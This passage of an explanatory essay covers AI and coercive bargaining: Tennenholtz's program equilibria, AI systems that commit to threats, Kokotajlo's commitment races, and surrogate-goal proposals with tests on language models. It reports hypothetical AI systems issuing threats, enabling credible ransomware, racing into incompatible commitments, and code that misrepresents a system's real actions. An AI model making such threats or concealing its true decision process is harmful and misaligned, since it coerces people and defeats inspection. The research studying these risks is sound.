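The respondents also had better information than a real opponent would, because in the story British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was on. A real leader making the threat would have to prove this to the opponent. The experiments therefore show that automation can make a threat somewhat more persuasive to people who are sure the system is on. Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend such automation, and they note that Britain, China, France and the United States have made policy commitments to limit AI in nuclear command.

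### Systems that can commit but cannot bluff

An advanced AI system might also make threats itself. Their credibility would depend on how much others could learn about how the system makes decisions. In *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Clifton (2020) asks how bargaining might change if AI systems could read one another's code.

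Ordinary players who meet only once in a Prisoner's Dilemma will both defect. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz proved that if each player instead submits a program that can read the other's, both can cooperate with neither having a reason to switch. His program cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. With Clifton's payoffs, two copies of this program get −1 each, while a player who submits anything else meets defection and gets −2 at best.

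Readable code could support threats in the same way. If B can see that A's program always drives straight on in Chicken, B should swerve, and A doesn't need to seem mad. But B can also see if A's program is written to act mad and then swerve at the last moment. The sane defender in Kreps and Wilson's model benefits only because his challengers can't tell which type he is. An AI system that others could fully inspect would lose that advantage. It could still commit itself to a threat, but others would be able to tell if it was bluffing.

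But a program could avoid the assurance problem by visibly guaranteeing that those who comply will be safe, as well as that those who refuse will be punished. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report from the Cooperative AI Foundation, warns that ransomware would become more effective if hackers could credibly commit to restoring a victim's data after payment. It adds that coercion with AI-controlled weapons might become more frequent if threats could depend on complicated demands. These are conjectures about systems that do not yet exist.

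A rival would also need to know that the code it had read was the code controlling the AI's actions. Clifton gives the example of two robots that make their moves by pressing buttons. One robot's program might choose to cooperate while its hand pressed the other button. Today's language models are harder to inspect than such a program because their behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers rather than a short list of rules.

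An opaque AI system might be easier to mistake for an irrational one, but that would not necessarily give it bargaining power. Clifton points out that AI systems lack the evolved signals, such as visible anger, that make some human threats convincing. If an AI system behaves strangely, its opponent has to decide whether the system is bluffing, malfunctioning or pursuing unfamiliar goals.

Suppose an opponent loses 20 if it complies and a total of 100 if it is punished, whether or not it complied. A bluffing system never punishes. A system with strange goals always punishes defiance and never punishes compliance. A malfunctioning system punishes half the time, whatever the opponent does. The opponent thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the system is bluffing, a 60 percent chance that it is malfunctioning and a 10 percent chance that it has strange goals. Defiance carries a 40 percent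 risk of punishment, twice Ellsberg's critical risk of 20 percent. But the opponent resists, because it expects to lose 44 by complying and only 40 by resisting. If the whole 40 percent risk came from strange goals, it would comply. Odd behaviour therefore has little coercive value when people attribute it to a malfunction.

Clifton also asks whether a system that was becoming harder to understand would hurry to make commitments while others could still verify them.

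### Threatening a machine that reads people well

An AI system that judges people well might recognize that a human leader threatening it was feigning madness, but how much that mattered would depend on the size of the threat.

Suppose 3 of every 100 leaders who act mad really are mad, and an AI system classifies both the sane and the mad correctly 95 percent of the time. If the system judges a leader sane, it should still allow a 0.16 percent chance that he is mad. When complying means a loss of 20, the initial 3 percent chance of madness is enough to compel compliance if the punishment is a loss of more than 667. At 0.16 percent, the punishment must exceed about 12,300. Good prediction would therefore defeat feigned madness in most disputes, but might not in a dispute over human survival. The system would also misjudge one sane leader in twenty as mad, so when it judges a leader mad, it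 should put the chance that he really is at 37 percent.

An AI's skill at reading people would not help it against Schelling's threat that leaves something to chance, because that threat doesn't depend on anyone seeming mad. A system disposed to ignore threats, like Parfit's islander, would not yield to someone who seemed mad, but its disposition would not protect it from someone who really was mad or from a machine that would retaliate automatically.

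*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) reports preliminary tests of how language models respond to threats. Some models seemed inclined never to give in. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats, such as a threat to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas, as readily as to harmful ones. Oesterheld and colleagues suspect that in the text models learn from, people who make odd threats usually have some reason to think the target will care. They had to add instructions to make the models more discriminating. A model that responds to pointless and harmful threats alike is not weighing the harm against its probability, so Ellsberg's theory would not predict how it would respond to a threatener who seems mad. The tests used older models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and the results may not hold for newer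 ones.

### Commitment races

If AI systems can bind themselves quickly and visibly, each has a reason to do so before its rivals. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argued that this could lead even highly capable systems into disaster. His argument concerns agents that choose only by expected consequences and don't care how their situation came about:

1. Such an agent will threaten anyone it expects to give in without retaliating.
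2. It will itself give in to a credible threat, unless it is worried enough about its reputation.
3. The agent that commits itself first can therefore largely control what the other does.
4. An agent that learns of a rival's commitment will adapt to it, so each wants to commit before it has learned or thought much.
5. Two agents that commit in ignorance of each other may make incompatible commitments that neither can withdraw.

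Suppose systems A and B are playing Chicken with the same payoffs as before. A expects B to bind itself to drive on unless B first learns that A has done so. If A waits, it will have to swerve and get −1. A thinks there is a 90 percent chance that B would learn of its commitment in time, so by binding itself now it expects 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10, or −0.1, which is better than −1. B makes the same calculation about A. Both bind themselves before either learns of the other's commitment, and each gets −10.

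At least one of them was overconfident, because they can't both have had a 90 percent chance of being first. If they had agreed on which was quicker, the slower one would have waited. The danger in this example comes from mistaken beliefs about speed as well as the wish to commit.

Kokotajlo stresses that which agent commits "first" depends on what each has learned about the other when it commits, not necessarily on clock time. If two systems can predict each other in detail, they may race to commit before they have exchanged a message. Thinking further then becomes risky, because either system may discover a commitment by the other that forces it to yield.

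In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each commit to punishing bullies. One defines bullying as demanding more than a side's share under the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. Years later they meet, and their commitments lock them into war.

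These rules can give very different answers. Suppose two systems can choose any settlement on a straight line between one that gives A 50 and B 100 and one that gives A 100 and B nothing. The Nash solution gives A 50 and B 100, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each about 67. If B has committed itself to the first rule and A to the second, each will think the other is making an unfair demand. Neither has made a mathematical error, since each rule is provably the only one that satisfies a particular list of reasonable requirements.

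One objection is that intelligent systems would foresee such disasters and make better commitments. Kokotajlo replied that the pressure to commit early could make them act before they were wise enough to see the problem. Another objection is that people rarely carry out ruinous threats. He answered that an AI system could bind itself by changing its code, might find it easier to convince others that it had done so, and might have less reason to fear retaliation or a bad reputation. A third objection is that any system foolish enough to enter such a race would be too foolish to do much harm, to which he replied only that he hoped so.

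Kokotajlo called his claims "weakly held" and did not say that disaster was the most likely outcome. No one has proved mathematically that advanced AI systems would race in this way, or tested the idea experimentally on the kind of systems he had in mind.

Clifton suggests that an agent could commit to carrying out its threat only if the other side refuses a reasonable division of the prize. In Chicken, for example, both drivers could agree to swerve. Clifton admits that this fails if the agents disagree about what is reasonable. Letting agents observe each other may not be enough either. A government that watches its rival closely may find a doomsday device before the device is ready, but a rival that knows it is being watched has more reason to build one.

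A compulsory delay before commitments become binding might help, because A and B could then see that both had chosen to drive on, and either could withdraw. They might still compete over who withdrew, so somebody would have to set rules for that too.

### Making failed threats less harmful

Another proposal accepts that some threats will fail and tries to reduce the damage when someone carries them out. Tobias Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* proposes that an agent adopt an extra, meaningless goal as a "honeypot" for threats. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld had the idea in unpublished work in 2016. Baumann published it in 2017 and named it "surrogate goals".

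For example, a business owner might tell his AI agent to care as much about a rival burning $100 as about the rival spending $100 on advertisements against him. The rival can then threaten to burn money. If the agent refuses and the rival carries out the threat, the owner loses nothing.

Clifton works through a similar case with these payoffs:

| | Threatener gets | Target gets |
|---|---|---|
| **No threat** | 0 | 0 |
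| **Agent gives in to either threat** | +5 | −5 |
| **Agent refuses, threatener harms the real goal** | −2 | −10 |
| **Agent refuses, threatener harms the surrogate goal** | −1.9 | 0 |

Suppose the agent gives in 70 percent of the time, whichever goal the threatener chooses. Threatening the real goal is worth 2.9 to the threatener on average, and threatening the surrogate is worth 2.93, so he threatens the surrogate. The target's expected loss falls from 6.5 to 3.5. The agent has to give in as often as before, because if it ignored threats against the surrogate, the threatener would go back to threatening the real goal.

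Oesterheld and the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer generalised the idea in 2022 as "safe Pareto improvements". A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. It is safe if nobody can end up worse off, however the parties would otherwise have behaved. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2024) defines it for agents that act through programs. Whatever programs the players start with, the changed programs must leave every player at least as well off. The paper describes a way to build such programs, called renegotiation, in which the new programs replace any wasteful outcome the originals would have produced with one that is better for both players.

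The guarantee compares the new programs with the original ones, so it does not cover a player who would start with a different program because of the change. Suppose two countries dispute a territory worth 100. The stronger has a 60 percent chance of winning a war in which each side would lose 50 from the fighting. If they fight, their expected payoffs are 10 and −10. If they let a trusted computer simulation decide the war instead, their expected payoffs are 60 and 40, so both gain if they would otherwise have fought. But without the simulation, the weaker country does better to surrender and get 0 than to fight, so the simulation may give it a reason to stop surrendering. The stronger country would then get 60 instead of 100. A surrogate goal avoids this problem if the agent minds a threat to the surrogate as much as it would mind a real one.

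The main objection to surrogate goals is that the target doesn't know how much a threatener loses by carrying out a threat. Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals and private information*, notes that this makes it hard to attract threats to the surrogate without making threats more attractive overall. Suppose Clifton's agent gives in only 20 percent of the time. A threat to the real goal is worth 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 2, or −0.6, to the threatener, so nobody makes one. But threateners who lose only 1 by harming the surrogate gain 0.2 on average by threatening it. The target, which faced no threats before, now loses 1 on average. Threateners who lose 3 by harming the surrogate will still aim any threats they make at the real goal. A surrogate also doesn't protect the target from an enemy who wants to hurt it for its own sake.

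Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could treat surrogate threats as real ones. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally expensive surrogate threat to burn money. Instructing a model to adopt the surrogate goal worked poorly. Fine-tuning, or further training on examples of the desired responses, worked much better. So did a three-step method in which the model decided whether a threat was a surrogate, translated it into the ordinary threat, and then answered the translation without seeing the original. Hiding the original matters because a model that knows the threat is harmless may be less willing to give in.

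They also tested the models on 1,216 situations in which someone might burn money without making a threat, because an agent shouldn't waste its owner's resources on saving other people's money. The three-step method changed the models' choices in these situations by at most about 1 to 5 percentage points, compared with about 9 for fine-tuning. GPT-3.5, an older model, often refused to translate the threats, so its three-step results covered only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

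These results show that some language models can respond to a surrogate threat much as they would to a real one. No threatener in the experiment chose which goal to threaten, so it did not test whether a real threatener would believe the agent's stated goals and target the surrogate goal.
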